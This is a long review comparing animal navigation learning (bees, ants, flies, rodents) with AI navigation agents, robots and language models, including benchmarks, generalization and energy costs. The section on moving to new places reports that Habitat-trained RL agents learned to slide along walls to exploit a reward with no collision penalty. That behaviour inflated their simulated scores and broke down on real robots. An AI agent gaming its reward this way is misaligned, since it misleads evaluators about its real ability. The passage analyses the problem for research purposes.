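No published study seems to have tested a newer language model in this labyrinth. The closest test is *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026), which turned nine standard rodent experiments into text grids and ran 13 language models on them without telling the models the goal. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, averaged a success rate of 86.7 per cent, compared with 78.9 per cent for rodents and 38 per cent for random actions.

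The rodent figure is only a rough reference. Bugaud estimated it from published learning curves for animals that had already had several training sessions, and no rodent ran the text version. The models also sometimes had an easier view, since one of the three displays showed the whole maze from above, and the "hidden" platform in the water maze appeared on the grid as a symbol. Each model's score on a task comes from the display on which it did best.

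The averages also combine very different results on individual tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in every trial of a maze that requires remembering which arms have already been visited, compared with a rodent reference of 70 per cent. But on a task much like the shock-avoidance test that half of the zebrafish failed, most of the leading models scored only 10 to 40 per cent, compared with a rat reference of 70 per cent.

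In *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026), language models explore mazes one step at a time and receive only text descriptions of what happens. On the hardest set of mazes, GPT-5.5 succeeded about 30 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about 40 per cent, even with twice the usual number of steps, while people do far better. The paper came out before GPT-6 Astra, which learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than people, so it probably understates how well the best models can now do in a maze.

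### An agent modelled on the insect brain

Lu and Webb took their idea from ants carrying food home. An ant heads for its nest by path integration, gets past whatever is in the way and takes a better path on later trips. Their agent has one part modelled on the central complex, which steers, and one modelled on the mushroom body, which remembers. It has a colour camera, exact position and heading, and a goal at given coordinates, much like the RL agents in Habitat. It works in five steps:

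1. The agent turns until it faces within 10 degrees of the goal, then moves forward 25 centimetres at a time.
2. If it hits something, it briefly replaces the goal with a temporary target. This target points away from the obstacle at first and then swings round to run alongside it. After a fixed time the agent heads for the goal again.
3. The agent shrinks each camera image to a small grey picture, sharpens the edges and feeds it through fixed random connections to 32,000 model Kenyon cells. Only the 320 most strongly driven cells become active, so each view produces its own sparse pattern.
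4. Every Kenyon cell connects to two output neurons, one for the left and one for the right. These 64,000 connections are the only part of the agent that learns, and they all start with a strength of 1. After a collision on the left, the agent weakens the left-hand connections of the cells that were active just before the impact. When its escape ends, it weakens the right-hand connections of the cells that are active then. A collision on the right does the reverse.
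5. As the agent travels, it adds a correction of 180° × (*z*ₗ − *z*ᵣ) to its heading, where *z*ₗ and *z*ᵣ are the average strengths of the active cells' left and right connections.

Suppose, for illustration, that a collision on the left halves the strength of the connections involved. If the agent later sees exactly the same view, *z*ₗ is 0.5 and *z*ᵣ is 1, so it aims 90 degrees further to the right. If the new view activates only a quarter of the same cells, *z*ₗ is 0.875 and the correction is 22.5 degrees. An unrelated view would share about three cells by chance, and the correction would be under one degree, too small to cause a turn. The agent therefore steers away from things that look like what it has hit, and the closer the resemblance, the larger the correction.

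Lu and Webb ran 100 tests in Habitat buildings, each with a new start and goal, using an agent with no prior training. They erased its memory between tests and limited each attempt to 500 steps. The agent succeeded on its first attempt at 84 per cent of the routes, with an SPL (success weighted by path length) of 0.48.

| Agent | Steps of training before the test | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
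| Insect-inspired agent, first attempt | None | 84% | 0.48 |
| Mapping program with colour and depth, Savva and colleagues | None | 62% | 0.51 |
| Colour-camera RL agent, Savva and colleagues | 75 million | 64% | 0.46 |
| Colour-camera RL agent, Wijmans and colleagues (2019) | 2.5 billion | 99.1% | 0.93 |
| Later colour-camera RL agent, trained on better scans | 1.5 billion | 100% | 0.90 |

The insect-inspired agent succeeded more often than an RL agent trained for 75 million steps, which is 150,000 times the maximum for one attempt. But agents trained for billions of steps almost never fail, and they take much shorter routes than the insect-inspired agent, so Lu and Webb are too generous in describing its performance as comparable to that of the best recent models.

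### How much comes from the built-in rules

Lu and Webb also tested simpler versions of the agent. The simplest had only the first step, heading for the goal, and often got stuck behind obstacles. Adding the escape reflex improved it so much that, without a camera or learning, it did about as well as the mapping program and the RL agent trained for 75 million steps. Adding vision and learning raised success to 84 per cent but hardly changed the SPL. If the reflex-only agent's success rate was in the low sixties, learning added about 20 percentage points on the first attempt, and Lu and Webb's hand-written rules accounted for the rest.

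Learning mattered more on difficult routes and on repeated attempts. Lu and Webb let the agent try each route up to 20 times. The simulator has no randomness, so a reflex-only agent that fails once repeats the same movements and fails every time. The full agent solved some of these routes and usually reached its best performance after a few attempts.

After each attempt, Lu and Webb's agent kept the changes to its connections only if its SPL (success weighted by path length) had improved. For a fixed route, this means checking whether it had reached the goal by a shorter path, which an animal could estimate from its own movements. When the agent had to keep every change, it did worse, because it stored so many views that it began to treat open space as an obstacle.

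The ranking changed in iGibson, a second simulator with more realistic physics. The agent that only headed for the goal did better than the one with the escape reflex, because the simulated robot could slide along walls without damage. But this agent collided very often, and a real robot might not have survived. The reflex cut collisions about tenfold, and learning cut them further. In one test the robot's steering pulled strongly to the left. The full agent found a nearly optimal path within a few attempts, while the reflex-only agent hit the same obstacles all 20 times.

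### Whether the comparison is fair

The exact position signal gives the insect-inspired agent a large advantage over a real insect, whose position estimate drifts as it travels. Most of the RL agents in Habitat had the same signal, so it is no advantage over them. Wijmans and colleagues' agent did very badly without the signal, and the insect-inspired agent would have no direction to follow, since all its other rules depend on heading for the goal. Two of the trained models that Lu and Webb list for comparison were tested without exact position, so their scores come from a harder task.

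The standard Habitat task doesn't report collisions. Lu and Webb argue that this matters little, because an agent that orders a 25-centimetre move and travels less can infer that it hit something. The information is available, but an RL agent has to learn the connection through training, while the insect-inspired agent starts with a rule for using it. An RL agent in the standard task also has to learn when to stop, whereas the insect-inspired agent's attempt ends when it reaches the goal. A stopping rule is easy to write given exact coordinates, but an RL agent still needs experience to learn it.

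Lu and Webb copied the trained models' scores from the original papers instead of rerunning the models. Most scores come from the same simulator and set of buildings, but one comes from a different simulator and set of buildings, so Lu and Webb multiplied it by about 1.3 in their main comparison. Some models also had depth sensors or noisy images. Small differences between scores therefore mean little, but the difference between 500 steps and 75 million is much too large to come from these mismatches.

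The insect-inspired agent takes inefficient routes. Dividing its SPL by its success rate gives about 0.57, so on the routes it completed, it often travelled nearly twice as far as necessary. The ratio is 0.72 for the RL agent trained for 75 million steps and 0.94 for the one trained for 2.5 billion. An agent trained in many buildings has learned what doorways and corridors look like before it enters a new one, whereas the insect-inspired agent learns about an obstacle by hitting it. The only person tested in an earlier study of similar buildings scored an SPL of 0.87, presumably because of a lifetime of walking through buildings.

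People design homes and offices to be easy to walk through, so the simple rule of heading for the goal and sidestepping obstacles often works there. In a maze like the mice's labyrinth, the same rule would lead into a dead end.

Lu and Webb tested the agent only in simulation, where the lighting never changes. One of the trained models in their comparison succeeded in 96 per cent of simulated trials but only 11 per cent of real-world trials without further training. Lu and Webb expect a smaller drop for their agent, because it learns on the spot and the light changes less within one attempt than between a simulator and a real room.

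## How far the learning carries over to new situations

Generalization is the ability to handle situations that differ from training. Three kinds matter for navigation, and a learner can be good at one and poor at another.

| Kind of generalization | Example for a bee | Example for an artificial agent |
|---|---|---|
| New position in a known place | Getting home from a spot near the hive where it has never been | Starting from a new point in a building where it trained |
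| New place | Finding its way after a beekeeper moves the hive | Reaching a goal in a building it has never entered |
| New task or rule | Applying a rule learned with some pictures to other pictures | Playing a game with unfamiliar rules |

### New positions in a known place

Young bees can often get home from unfamiliar places after a single long orientation flight. In Degen and colleagues' radar experiments, bees released outside the area they had explored got home in 25 of at most 35 attempts. Biologists disagree about how bees do this.

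Kheradmand and Nieh (2019), in *The Role of Landscapes and Landmarks in Bee Navigation*, distinguish two kinds of memory that a bee might have. Route memory consists of views of particular places and the paths between them, so the bee can travel only by paths it knows. Landscape memory also records where places lie in relation to one another. If a bee with landscape memory had flown from its hive to each of two feeders, it could fly straight from one feeder to the other without having taken that path before. The psychologist Edward Tolman called such a memory a cognitive map.

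Researchers test whether a bee has a mental map by catching it as it leaves the hive for a familiar feeder and releasing it somewhere else. A bee that remembers only the route should set off in the usual compass direction and miss the feeder, while a bee with a map should head straight for it. In 1986 James Gould reported that bees headed for the feeder. Fred Dyer repeated the experiment in 1991 and found that bees headed for the feeder only when released at a site with a view of familiar landmarks. Bees released down in a quarry set off in the direction they would have taken from the hive.

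Radar tracking provided better evidence that bees have a mental map. In 2005 Randolf Menzel and colleagues tracked bees that had been moved to a new place in flat, open country. The bees first flew the course they would have taken if they had not been moved, then searched, and finally flew straight home from places where they could not see the hive. Some went by way of the feeder. In 2014 a team that included Menzel used an anaesthetic to delay bees' internal clocks, which made them misjudge direction when using the sun. These bees set off in the wrong direction but still got home about as well as untreated ones, and the team concluded that they had a map that did not depend on the sun. Critics replied that the bees could have found their bearings by matching the skyline to remembered views.

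An animal can work out some short cuts without a map. *The internal maps of insects*, a 2019 review by Barbara Webb, describes a model in which insects store path-integration vectors to several places, all in the same coordinates, and also remember views. Such an insect could work out a short cut between two places by subtracting one vector from the other, without storing any link between them. If one feeder is 300 metres east of the hive and another is 400 metres north of it, the second is 300 metres west and 400 metres north of the first, a straight flight of 500 metres.

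Subtraction can't explain how a bee copes after an experimenter has carried it somewhere, because its running estimate doesn't include that journey. Stored views could explain it. Kheradmand and Nieh report that when Cartwright and Collett enlarged the landmarks around a food source, the bees searched farther away, at the distance where the landmarks looked the same size as before. By moving to match a stored view, a bee can reach a remembered spot from places it has never been, as long as it can see some of the same features.

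Bees can use distant landmarks to get home from new places kilometres away. In 2011 Pahl and colleagues released foragers up to 13 kilometres from their hive. Those released to the east got home more often and faster. Pahl's team attributed this to large landmarks that the bees knew from the view at the hive. Navigating by a map would not obviously favour one direction.

Kheradmand and Nieh consider the dispute unsettled, because excluding every simpler mechanism takes many experiments. They add that a network of known paths seems to explain human navigation better than a true map does, so bees that lack a map may still navigate much as people do.

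A clear weakness of view memory is that it depends on the direction of travel. In 2006 Rüdiger Wehner and colleagues studied desert ants that walked to food by one path and home by another. When the researchers moved homeward-bound ants onto their outward path, the ants behaved as if lost, although they regularly walked that path in the other direction.

Artificial agents trained in one place can be even more rigid. Suomela, Takahata and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments*, trained networks to steer pavement robots towards given coordinates by imitating people who had driven such robots over the internet. Networks trained on 25 hours of driving around a single site (about 360,000 images at four a second) tended to repeat the route they had seen and ignore the goal. In Wuhan, where the test route crossed one central spot several times with a different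 goal each time, the robot often took the wrong part of the route.

Other systems are more flexible. *QuadVerse* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that trained only in a virtual reconstruction of the place where it would work. It succeeded in 84 per cent of 25 real trials with random starting points and goals, compared with 92 per cent in simulation. The drone in *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights* can get home from far outside the small area where it trained.

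### New places

Experience in one landscape seems to help a bee in another. Foragers learn more on their first flight at a new site than young bees do, though partly because they fly farther. Foragers still need that flight to learn the new landmarks.

An agent trained in Habitat needs no such flight in a new building, because it has learned something about buildings in general. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) compared a trained agent with a program that headed for the goal and followed any wall in its way. The program had a complete map, always followed the wall in the better direction and never got stuck. It still had an SPL of 0.46 in unfamiliar buildings, against 0.59 for the agent. On routes longer than 10 metres, the program scored 0.05 and the agent 0.23.

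These scores come from simulated buildings. Kadian and colleagues tested how well simulation predicts a real robot's performance. They trained nine agents for 500 million steps each, then ran them on a robot in a laboratory room with cardboard obstacles and in a simulation built from a 3D scan of the room. Nearly all the agents succeeded almost every time in the scan, but their success rates on the robot varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

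Much of the mismatch came from sliding. When an agent in Habitat walks into a wall at an angle, the simulator moves it along the wall instead of stopping it. Suppose the shortest route runs beside a wall and the agent faces the wall at 30 degrees. A forward move slides the agent about 22 centimetres along the route and earns about 0.21 under the reward that Savva and colleagues used. Turning parallel to the wall first would take three turns, each of which reduces the reward by 0.01 and brings the agent no closer to the goal. The reward contains no penalty for touching a wall, so training reinforces pushing against walls. Habitat also measured each move as a straight line from start to finish, so an agent that slid round a corner could score as if it had cut through the wall.

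On the real robot, a bump sensor stops the motors on contact, so an agent that has learned to slide along obstacles gets stuck. When Kadian and colleagues turned sliding off in the simulated tests, without retraining the agents, the correlation between success in simulation and success on the robot rose to 0.844. Turning it off also lowered the SPL of a depth agent trained with sliding from 0.66 to 0.35 in unfamiliar simulated buildings. An insect can't pick up a habit like this, because it learns in the same physical world where it later navigates.

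Sliding can't explain the sharpest drop in the literature, the fall in success from 96 to 11 per cent that Lu and Webb cite, because Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues (2022) trained their agent with sliding turned off. *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* reports both figures, but the 11 per cent is one success in nine attempts. On average the robot covered 92 per cent of the way to the goal, and it avoided obstacles well. Its main difficulty was stopping within the required 36 centimetres, since covering 92 per cent of a 10-metre route leaves 80 centimetres to go. Nine attempts are still enough to show a large drop, because a robot with a true success rate above 50 per cent would very rarely succeed only once in nine.

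Partsey and colleagues' agent had no position sensor. It estimated each movement by comparing successive camera images and added up the estimates. This is a form of path integration, and it drifts as an insect's does. In simulated trials, the policy succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time when given its exact position and 96 per cent when it used its estimated position. These rates fell to 94 and 79 per cent when it was tested in a second set of scanned buildings. The agent's ability to navigate buildings therefore carried over much better than its ability to estimate its own movement. An insect can correct its drift with remembered views of home, but this agent had never seen its goal.

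Newer systems lose less performance when they move from simulation to the real world, though most of the tests are small. *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a flying robot with a camera that registers only changes in brightness. It succeeded in 83 per cent of trials in unfamiliar simulated scenes, and in 100, 83 and 67 per cent in three real arenas. The robot in *ReaDy-Go* (2026) trained on reconstructions of three real places and succeeded in just over half of its trials in a fourth. In ten trials for *Robust Scene Transfer for PointGoal Navigation via Privileged Sensor Guided Contrastive Learning* (2026), a wheeled robot succeeded 60 per cent of the time indoors and 40 per cent outdoors. Most of its failures were collisions with unfamiliar obstacles, such as a small kerb.

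The longest single run comes from *UrbanVerse* (2025), which trained an agent in simulated streets built from city-tour videos. The agent drove a delivery robot 337 metres through real streets without a collision, following satellite waypoints 10 metres apart, with two human interventions. *UrbanVerse* also compared its agent with large pretrained navigation models. The models that had learned from recordings, without acting in the scenes, succeeded mainly on clear routes and failed when obstacles appeared.

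Extra training in simulation can make a general pretrained model more useful for navigation. *ScaffoldNav* (2026) started from Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles images and text, and taught it to reason about depth. The model then guided a four-legged robot through unfamiliar real places using only a colour camera and written instructions. Without the extra training, it tended to take the wrong branch where a route split.

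Variety of experience matters more than quantity for performance in new places. Suomela and colleagues trained another network on 3,600 hours of driving from 153 places, or about 52 million images, none from within 95 kilometres of the test sites. In four countries it needed 0.86 human interventions per 100 metres, compared with 1.86 for the networks trained at the test sites. Adding 25 hours of driving from each test site reduced this to 0.67.

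More driving in the same places soon stopped helping, but each doubling of the number of places cut failures by about 15 per cent. At that rate, halving the failures would take about 19 times as many places. A bee doesn't need to train in so many places beforehand, because it learns each new place when it gets there.

### New tasks and rules

In 2004 Shaowu Zhang and colleagues at the Australian National University tested whether honeybees could apply a rule to pictures they had never seen. Each bee entered a maze through a hole in a sample picture and then saw four pictures on a far wall: a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem and a landscape. Each had a tube in the middle, and the tube in the picture that matched the sample led to sugar water. Every ten minutes, after about two rewarded visits per bee, the researchers changed the sample and shuffled the four pictures, so a bee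 couldn't succeed by returning to the same picture or position.

Testing began on the third day of training, after about 80 rewarded visits per bee. The bees chose the matching picture about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. With two sets of new pictures they scored 62 and 61 per cent, so they had learned to match pictures in general, not just the four used in training.

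Zhang and colleagues then made the task harder by taking the sample from the training set and the four choices from another set, so the bees could only match by category, for example one landscape with a different landscape. The bees again chose correctly about 60 per cent of the time, even with a set of pictures that was new to them, although their training had rewarded only exact matches.

Control experiments ruled out some simpler explanations. When reward depended on telling apart two pictures of the same category, bees chose correctly 63 to 78 per cent of the time, so they weren't just confusing similar pictures. They could also match coloured pictures with grey versions. When the sample and all four choices were identical, the bees chose at random, so they weren't finding the sugar by smell.

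The bees may still have relied on fairly simple features. Every landscape had blue sky above and green or brown land below, and pictures in the same category tended to have similar fine detail. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the bees had concepts of flowers or landscapes as people do. Each category test used only about ten bees. The bees kept getting sugar during the tests, so they could have learned a little as they went, although the researchers limited each test to about two visits per bee.

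Eleni Shor, who posts as guicost on the forum LessWrong, attributes the modest 60 per cent to poor resolution, because each picture probably looked to the bees like an image of about 20 by 20 pixels. Shor also uses the experiment to compare how much computation bees and image classifiers need. Shor suspects that the bees spent most of their 80 visits working out the task, not learning the pictures. If so, they needed dozens of visits to learn the rule but almost none to learn each new picture.

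Bees can also apply a number they have learned to new objects. Science News Explores' *Brainy bees know two from three* describes how Zhang's team trained about 20 bees to fly to a hole marked with two or three blue dots. Bees that learned to look for three dots could then pick out three yellow stars or three lemons.

Learning from accidents may carry over too, though the evidence is weaker. Jeschke, Stahlsmeier and colleagues (2026), in *Bees exhibit behavioural flexibility to learned visual cues to prevent negative consequences*, flew bumblebees through a tunnel with a lit panel in the middle and a transparent barrier on one side of it. The panel changed colour as soon as the bee first hit the barrier. After five training flights, they moved the panel to a new position and removed the barrier. When the panel showed its pre-collision colour, 81 per cent of the bees passed on the side that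 had been clear, compared with 71 per cent when it showed its post-collision colour.

The bees may have learned each colour separately, or they may have generalized, learning the first and responding to the second in the same way. Jeschke and colleagues consider both plausible. The bees may also have responded to the panel's light rather than its colour. With the panel switched off, 58 per cent still chose the clear side, and in tests of 21 to 24 bees the difference between 58 and 71 per cent could easily be chance.

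Artificial agents trained on a single task usually need more training for a new one. Pretrained models are much more flexible, and GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than people needed. Their advantage is less clear on physical tasks. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), an agent that combined an existing language model with a trained grasping policy completed 29 of 45 tasks with a real robot arm. The grasping policy alone completed 24, and the difference could be due to chance. One of the tasks the agent completed involved unfamiliar kinds of objects, and all four trained policies in the comparison had failed it.

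### Where animals lead

Animals most clearly outperform machine learning at finding their way from new positions in a place they have barely seen. After one flight of several minutes, a young honeybee can get home from unexplored ground without being given coordinates. The networks that Suomela and colleagues trained at a single site had coordinates and 25 hours of driving, but still tended to ignore a new goal. Steering a robot along a pavement is a different task from flying home, so this comparison doesn't show how large the animals' lead is.

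It is harder to say whether bees or artificial agents do better in new places. A trained agent can reach its goal in a simulated building without any practice there, which a bee can't do in a new landscape. But the agent needs millions or billions of earlier training steps and usually an exact position signal, and real robots still stumble over kerbs. Testing bees and robots in the same unfamiliar place, with the same information about the goal, would be more informative.

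Researchers have barely tested insects and fish on new navigation rules. The best evidence that small brains can transfer a rule comes from a few dozen honeybees choosing between pictures near food. Zhang and colleagues had earlier found that bees could learn rules for getting through mazes and apply them flexibly, but no one has tested bees and artificial agents on the same change of rule. Lochner and colleagues' claim that no artificial system rivals bees at generalization therefore has good support for new positions but very little for new tasks, where pretrained models have improved fastest.

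## The energy cost of learning in brains and on computers

A learner that needs few samples doesn't necessarily use little energy. Comparisons of energy use also tend to mix up three quantities. The first is the power a brain or chip uses while applying what it has already learned, measured in watts (joules per second). The second is the energy a learner uses to learn a task, such as getting to know a new site. The third is the energy used before that to produce the learner, through evolution for an animal, or through design and earlier training for a machine. Setting a bee's brain, which runs on millionths of a watt, against a training run that used about a megawatt-hour compares the power used to run one learner with the energy used to produce another.

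### How much power a small brain uses

Biologists can calculate how much power a brain uses from how fast it consumes oxygen. For *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants* (2026), Perl, Coto and colleagues removed intact brains from ants of 11 species, put each in a tiny well of liquid containing sugar, and recorded for about an hour how fast the oxygen level fell. They assumed cells release 20.4 joules for each millilitre of oxygen they use. The brain of *Pogonomyrmex occidentalis* used 1.76 microwatts (millionths of a watt), or about 5 millionths of a millilitre of oxygen a minute. The brain of *P. rugosus* weighs twice as much but used only 1.64 microwatts. At these rates, either brain would use about 0.15 joules a day.

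An isolated ant brain gets no signals from eyes, antennae or legs, so it may use less energy than the brain of a walking ant. Energy use stayed steady throughout the test, which suggests that the brains were not deteriorating. The brain accounted for 6 per cent of resting energy use in the species with the largest workers and 38 per cent in one of the species with the smallest, compared with about 20 per cent in humans.

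Tait, Chicco and Naug (2024), in *Brain energy metabolism as an underlying basis*, measured the highest rate at which honeybee brain tissue could use oxygen with plenty of fuel, not its normal rate. The normal power use of a bee's brain can be roughly estimated from ants. If a harvester ant's brain has about 90,000 neurons, each neuron uses roughly 19 trillionths of a watt, and at that rate a million bee neurons would use about 20 microwatts. This estimate could easily be several times too high or too low, because Perl and colleagues found a tenfold difference in energy use per milligram of brain between their smallest and largest ants.

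No published wattage for a zebrafish brain seems to exist. *Analysis of oxygen consumption rates in zebrafish* (Konadu, Hosler and colleagues, 2023) reports measurements of whole embryos, larvae and adults, so its figures include muscle and every other organ. The method should work on a small vertebrate brain, since *Relationship between oxygen consumption and neuronal activity in a defined neural circuit* (Özugur, Kunz and Straka, 2020) used isolated tadpole preparations to study oxygen use in the brain. Until someone measures a zebrafish brain this way, neuron counts give only a wide range for its power use. A larva's 100,000 neurons would use about 2 microwatts at the ant's rate per neuron and about 23 at the human rate (20 watts shared among 86 billion neurons).

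### What a memory costs a fly

In 2005 Mery and Kawecki trained fruit flies to associate an odour with a mechanical shock and then took away their food. Girard, Jiang and van Rossum (2023) report in *Estimating the energy requirements for long term memory formation* that the trained flies died about 20 per cent sooner than controls, after allowing for the separate effects of the odour and the shock.

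Only some kinds of memory have this effect on flies. Spaced training, with rests between sessions, produces long-term memory, which requires the fly to make new proteins. Sessions in quick succession produce a different kind of memory, which fades within about four days and did not measurably shorten the flies' lives. In 2013 Plaçais and Preat found that flies formed no long-term memory of the shock if they went without food for 21 hours before spaced training and 24 hours after it.

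Memory from rapid training also takes energy. Pavlowsky, Silva and colleagues (2025) showed in *Neuronal fatty acid oxidation fuels memory after intensive learning in Drosophila* that it depends on neurons in the mushroom body burning fatty acids. Hunger doesn't suppress every lasting memory. In *Octopamine integrates the status of internal energy supply*, flies that had starved for longer formed a more stable memory of an odour that came with food. A hungry fly may have more to gain from remembering where food is than from remembering a shock.

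Girard and colleagues estimated the energy cost of one long-term memory in two ways. The first uses the shortened lifespan. A fly consumes about 7 microwatts, and trained flies died about 4.5 hours (16,200 seconds) early, so the memory cost about

0.000007 watts × 16,200 seconds ≈ 0.11 joules

The uncertainty is almost as large as the estimate, at 0.10 joules. To check the method, Girard and colleagues simulated 1,000 flies whose risk of death rose as their reserves ran down, and subtracted exactly 0.1 joules from the reserves of the trained ones. Working backwards from the simulated deaths, they estimated 0.095 joules, so the method introduces little error if the model of starvation is right.

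The second way to estimate the energy is from appetite, since flies drink about twice as much sugar water as usual just after training. In one experiment the extra sugar came to 0.042 joules per fly, with a standard deviation of 0.16. If a fly converts 43 per cent of that into usable chemical energy, forming the memory took about 0.02 joules, a fifth of the other estimate.

Sugar intake may be a poor guide to how much energy the brain uses. Watrobska, Codd and colleagues (2026), in *No detectable evidence for metabolic costs of long-term memory formation in honeybees*, found that bees that had learned an odour drank about 1.3 times as much sugar solution over 20 hours as bees that had not. The extra 11 microlitres contained roughly 5 milligrams of sugar, or over 80 joules. A brain running on 20 microwatts would take more than a month to use that much, so most of the sugar must have had some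 other use. The control bees had never entered the training apparatus, and training may have made the other bees hungrier. The researchers also measured carbon dioxide from groups of five bees and found no significant rise in metabolic rate after learning, although measuring whole groups could have missed a small rise.

If the estimate of 0.1 joules is right, one fly memory takes as much energy as an ant's brain uses in about 16 hours. Girard and colleagues think the fly stores about 10 bits, or 0.01 joules per bit. Writing a bit to a solid-state drive takes about half a billionth of a joule, about 20 million times less. Known changes at synapses don't account for the fly's energy use. Strengthening one synapse for an hour takes about 9 trillionths of a joule, so even strengthening 1,000 synapses would take only about a ten-millionth of the estimate. Girard and colleagues put the shortfall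 at a factor of a thousand, but their numbers don't support this. The rest of the energy may be used to replay the memory, or for changes in the fly's behaviour after an unpleasant experience. Training flies on two associations instead of one would help show whether the energy is used at synapses, because synaptic energy use should then roughly double.

### The energy used to train a navigation agent

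Wijmans and colleagues published the computing time for their 2.5-billion-step run but not the electricity it used. The time and the processors' rated power give an estimate:

1. The run used 64 Nvidia V100 graphics processors (GPUs) for 2.75 days, or 176 GPU-days.
2. That is 176 × 24 = 4,224 GPU-hours.
3. Nvidia rated one version of the V100 at 300 watts and another at 250. At 300 watts, the GPUs used 4,224 × 0.3 = 1,267 kilowatt-hours. At 250 watts, they used 1,056.
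4. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, so the total is 3.8 to 4.6 billion joules.

GPUs often draw less than their rated power, but the estimate leaves out the other parts of the computers, the cooling, and any earlier runs the team used to tune its methods. The true figure could be twice as high or somewhat lower.

At 300 watts, each step used about 1.8 joules for simulation and learning together. Most of the energy went into the last improvements. The agent reached 90 per cent of its peak in the first 100 million steps, which took eight GPUs less than a day and used under 58 kilowatt-hours, less than 5 per cent of the total.

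This training is the agent's counterpart to evolution, so its energy counts as part of the energy needed to produce a learner. Nobody has a sound estimate of the energy evolution used. If, purely for illustration, a million ants were alive at any time over 100 million years, each with a brain using 1.7 microwatts, their brains would have used about 5 million billion joules, over a million times as much as the training run. Evolution also shaped every other ability the ants have, so only a small part of that total would count towards navigation. The energy used by evolution or training can be divided among all the individuals that share the result. A colony's workers inherit the same circuits, and copying a trained network to a million robots would reduce the training energy to under 5,000 joules per robot.

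### Running trained networks on small computers

A robot needs energy for every decision it makes. Neuromorphic chips are designed to use less energy by imitating how neurons communicate. Their artificial neurons exchange brief pulses, called spikes, and a neuron that doesn't spike causes little computation.

In *Towards bio-inspired visual navigation*, Jiang, Zhou and Fang (2026) built a drone that flies around obstacles to a target, using a camera that registers only changes in brightness. They ran the network that chooses where to fly on Intel's Kapoho Bay neuromorphic device and a conventional version of it on two Nvidia processors. The two versions flew about equally well in simulation. The paper's power figures exclude the power each device uses when idle.

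| Device | Power above idle | Decisions per second | Energy per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090, a desktop GPU | 43 W | 2,078 | 20.69 mJ |
| Jetson Orin NX, an onboard computer, 25-watt mode | 5.3 W | 805 | 6.55 mJ |
| Jetson Orin NX, 10-watt mode | 2.0 W | 649 | 3.02 mJ |
| Kapoho Bay | 0.14 W | 172 | 0.81 mJ |

Jiang and colleagues emphasize that the neuromorphic device needed about 12 per cent of the energy the Jetson used in its 25-watt mode, but it needed 27 per cent of what the Jetson used in its more energy-efficient mode. The drone still carried a Jetson because the larger network that interprets the camera's signals did not fit on the neuromorphic device. Jiang and colleagues estimate that using spikes would cut that network's energy use by about 80 per cent, but they calculated this from the number of arithmetic operations and did not measure it on a chip. In real flights,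 the drone reached its target in 7 of 10 indoor trials and 9 of 10 outdoor ones.

A narrower job can take much less power. *A compact neuromorphic system for ultra-energy-efficient, on-device robot localization* (Hines, Milford and Fischer, 2024) describes a six-legged robot carrying a Speck chip, which combines a camera and a neuromorphic processor. The chip used an average of 2.7 milliwatts to recognize places along a route of up to about 40 metres. It used 327 millijoules for the run, compared with 2,968 for an older onboard computer running a simple image-matching method. The chip's first guess was right 64 per cent of the time indoors and 33 per cent outdoors, compared with 36 and 29 per cent for image matching.

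Neuromorphic hardware isn't always energy-efficient. In *The More the Merrier* (2026), a robot-control network of about 30,000 neurons used 78 millijoules per decision on Intel's newer Loihi 2 chips, nearly 100 times as much as Jiang and colleagues' smaller network. The sensing part of the network in *SpikingNav* (2026) took 3.92 joules and about 3.4 seconds to process a single sample, which is far too slow for steering a moving robot. According to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026), neuromorphic chips mostly run networks already trained on GPUs, so the energy they use to run a network doesn't include the energy used to train it.

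Even the Speck chip, which only recognizes places, uses about 1,500 times as much power as a harvester ant's brain. One decision on Kapoho Bay takes as much energy as the ant's brain uses in nearly eight minutes.

Copying an insect's wiring doesn't close the energy gap between brains and computers. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) simulated the whole FlyWire brain on 12 Loihi 2 chips in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*. Each chip draws at most about 1 watt, according to *The Potential Impact of Neuromorphic Computing on Radio Telescope Observatories* (2026), so the simulation needed up to about 12 watts. A whole living fly uses about 7 millionths of a watt. *FPGAFly* (Ye, 2026) describes a simulation of the larger male-fly connectome that runs slightly faster than real time on a single reprogrammable chip, but does not report its power use.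 Both simulations reproduce the fly's connections with simplified neurons, and neither tested learning.

### Comparing like with like

The table lists the three costs separately. The figures for the person, DQN and BBF are calculated from running time, assuming 20 watts for a human brain and 300 watts for a GPU.

| Cost | Learner | Energy or power |
|---|---|---|
| Running | Harvester ant's brain | 1.6–1.8 µW |
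| Running | Honeybee's brain, scaled up from the ant's | About 20 µW |
| Running | Speck chip recognizing places | 2.7 mW |
| Running | Kapoho Bay choosing a drone's path | 140 mW above idle |
| Running | Jetson Orin NX doing the same | 2.0–5.3 W above idle |
| Learning one task | Fly storing one long-term odour memory | About 0.02–0.1 J |
| Learning one task | Honeybee on its first 8.4-minute flight | About 0.01 J for the brain, 12 J for the whole bee |
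| Learning one task | Person exploring the mouse labyrinth for an hour | 72,000 J for the brain |
| Learning one task | DQN learning a simplified labyrinth | 18,000 J |
| Learning one task | BBF learning one Atari game | 6.5 million J |
| Producing the learner | Habitat agent, 2.5 billion steps | 3.8–4.6 billion J |
| Producing the learner | Insect, by evolution | No sound estimate |

The whole-bee figure assumes a bee that weighs a tenth of a gram and uses 240 milliwatts per gram, the lowest rate researchers measured for honeybees flying in a wind tunnel.

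Insect brains use far less energy than the computers that train agents. At 20 microwatts, a bee's brain would use about 100 joules in 60 days, which is enough energy for fewer than 60 of the Habitat agent's 2.5 billion training steps. But a brain needs a body to work, and flying uses about a thousand times as much power as the brain. An animal's energy also supports abilities that the agents lack, such as finding flowers, keeping its balance in wind and recognizing nestmates. Counting only the brain's energy therefore understates what the animal uses to navigate, but counting the whole body's energy overstates it.

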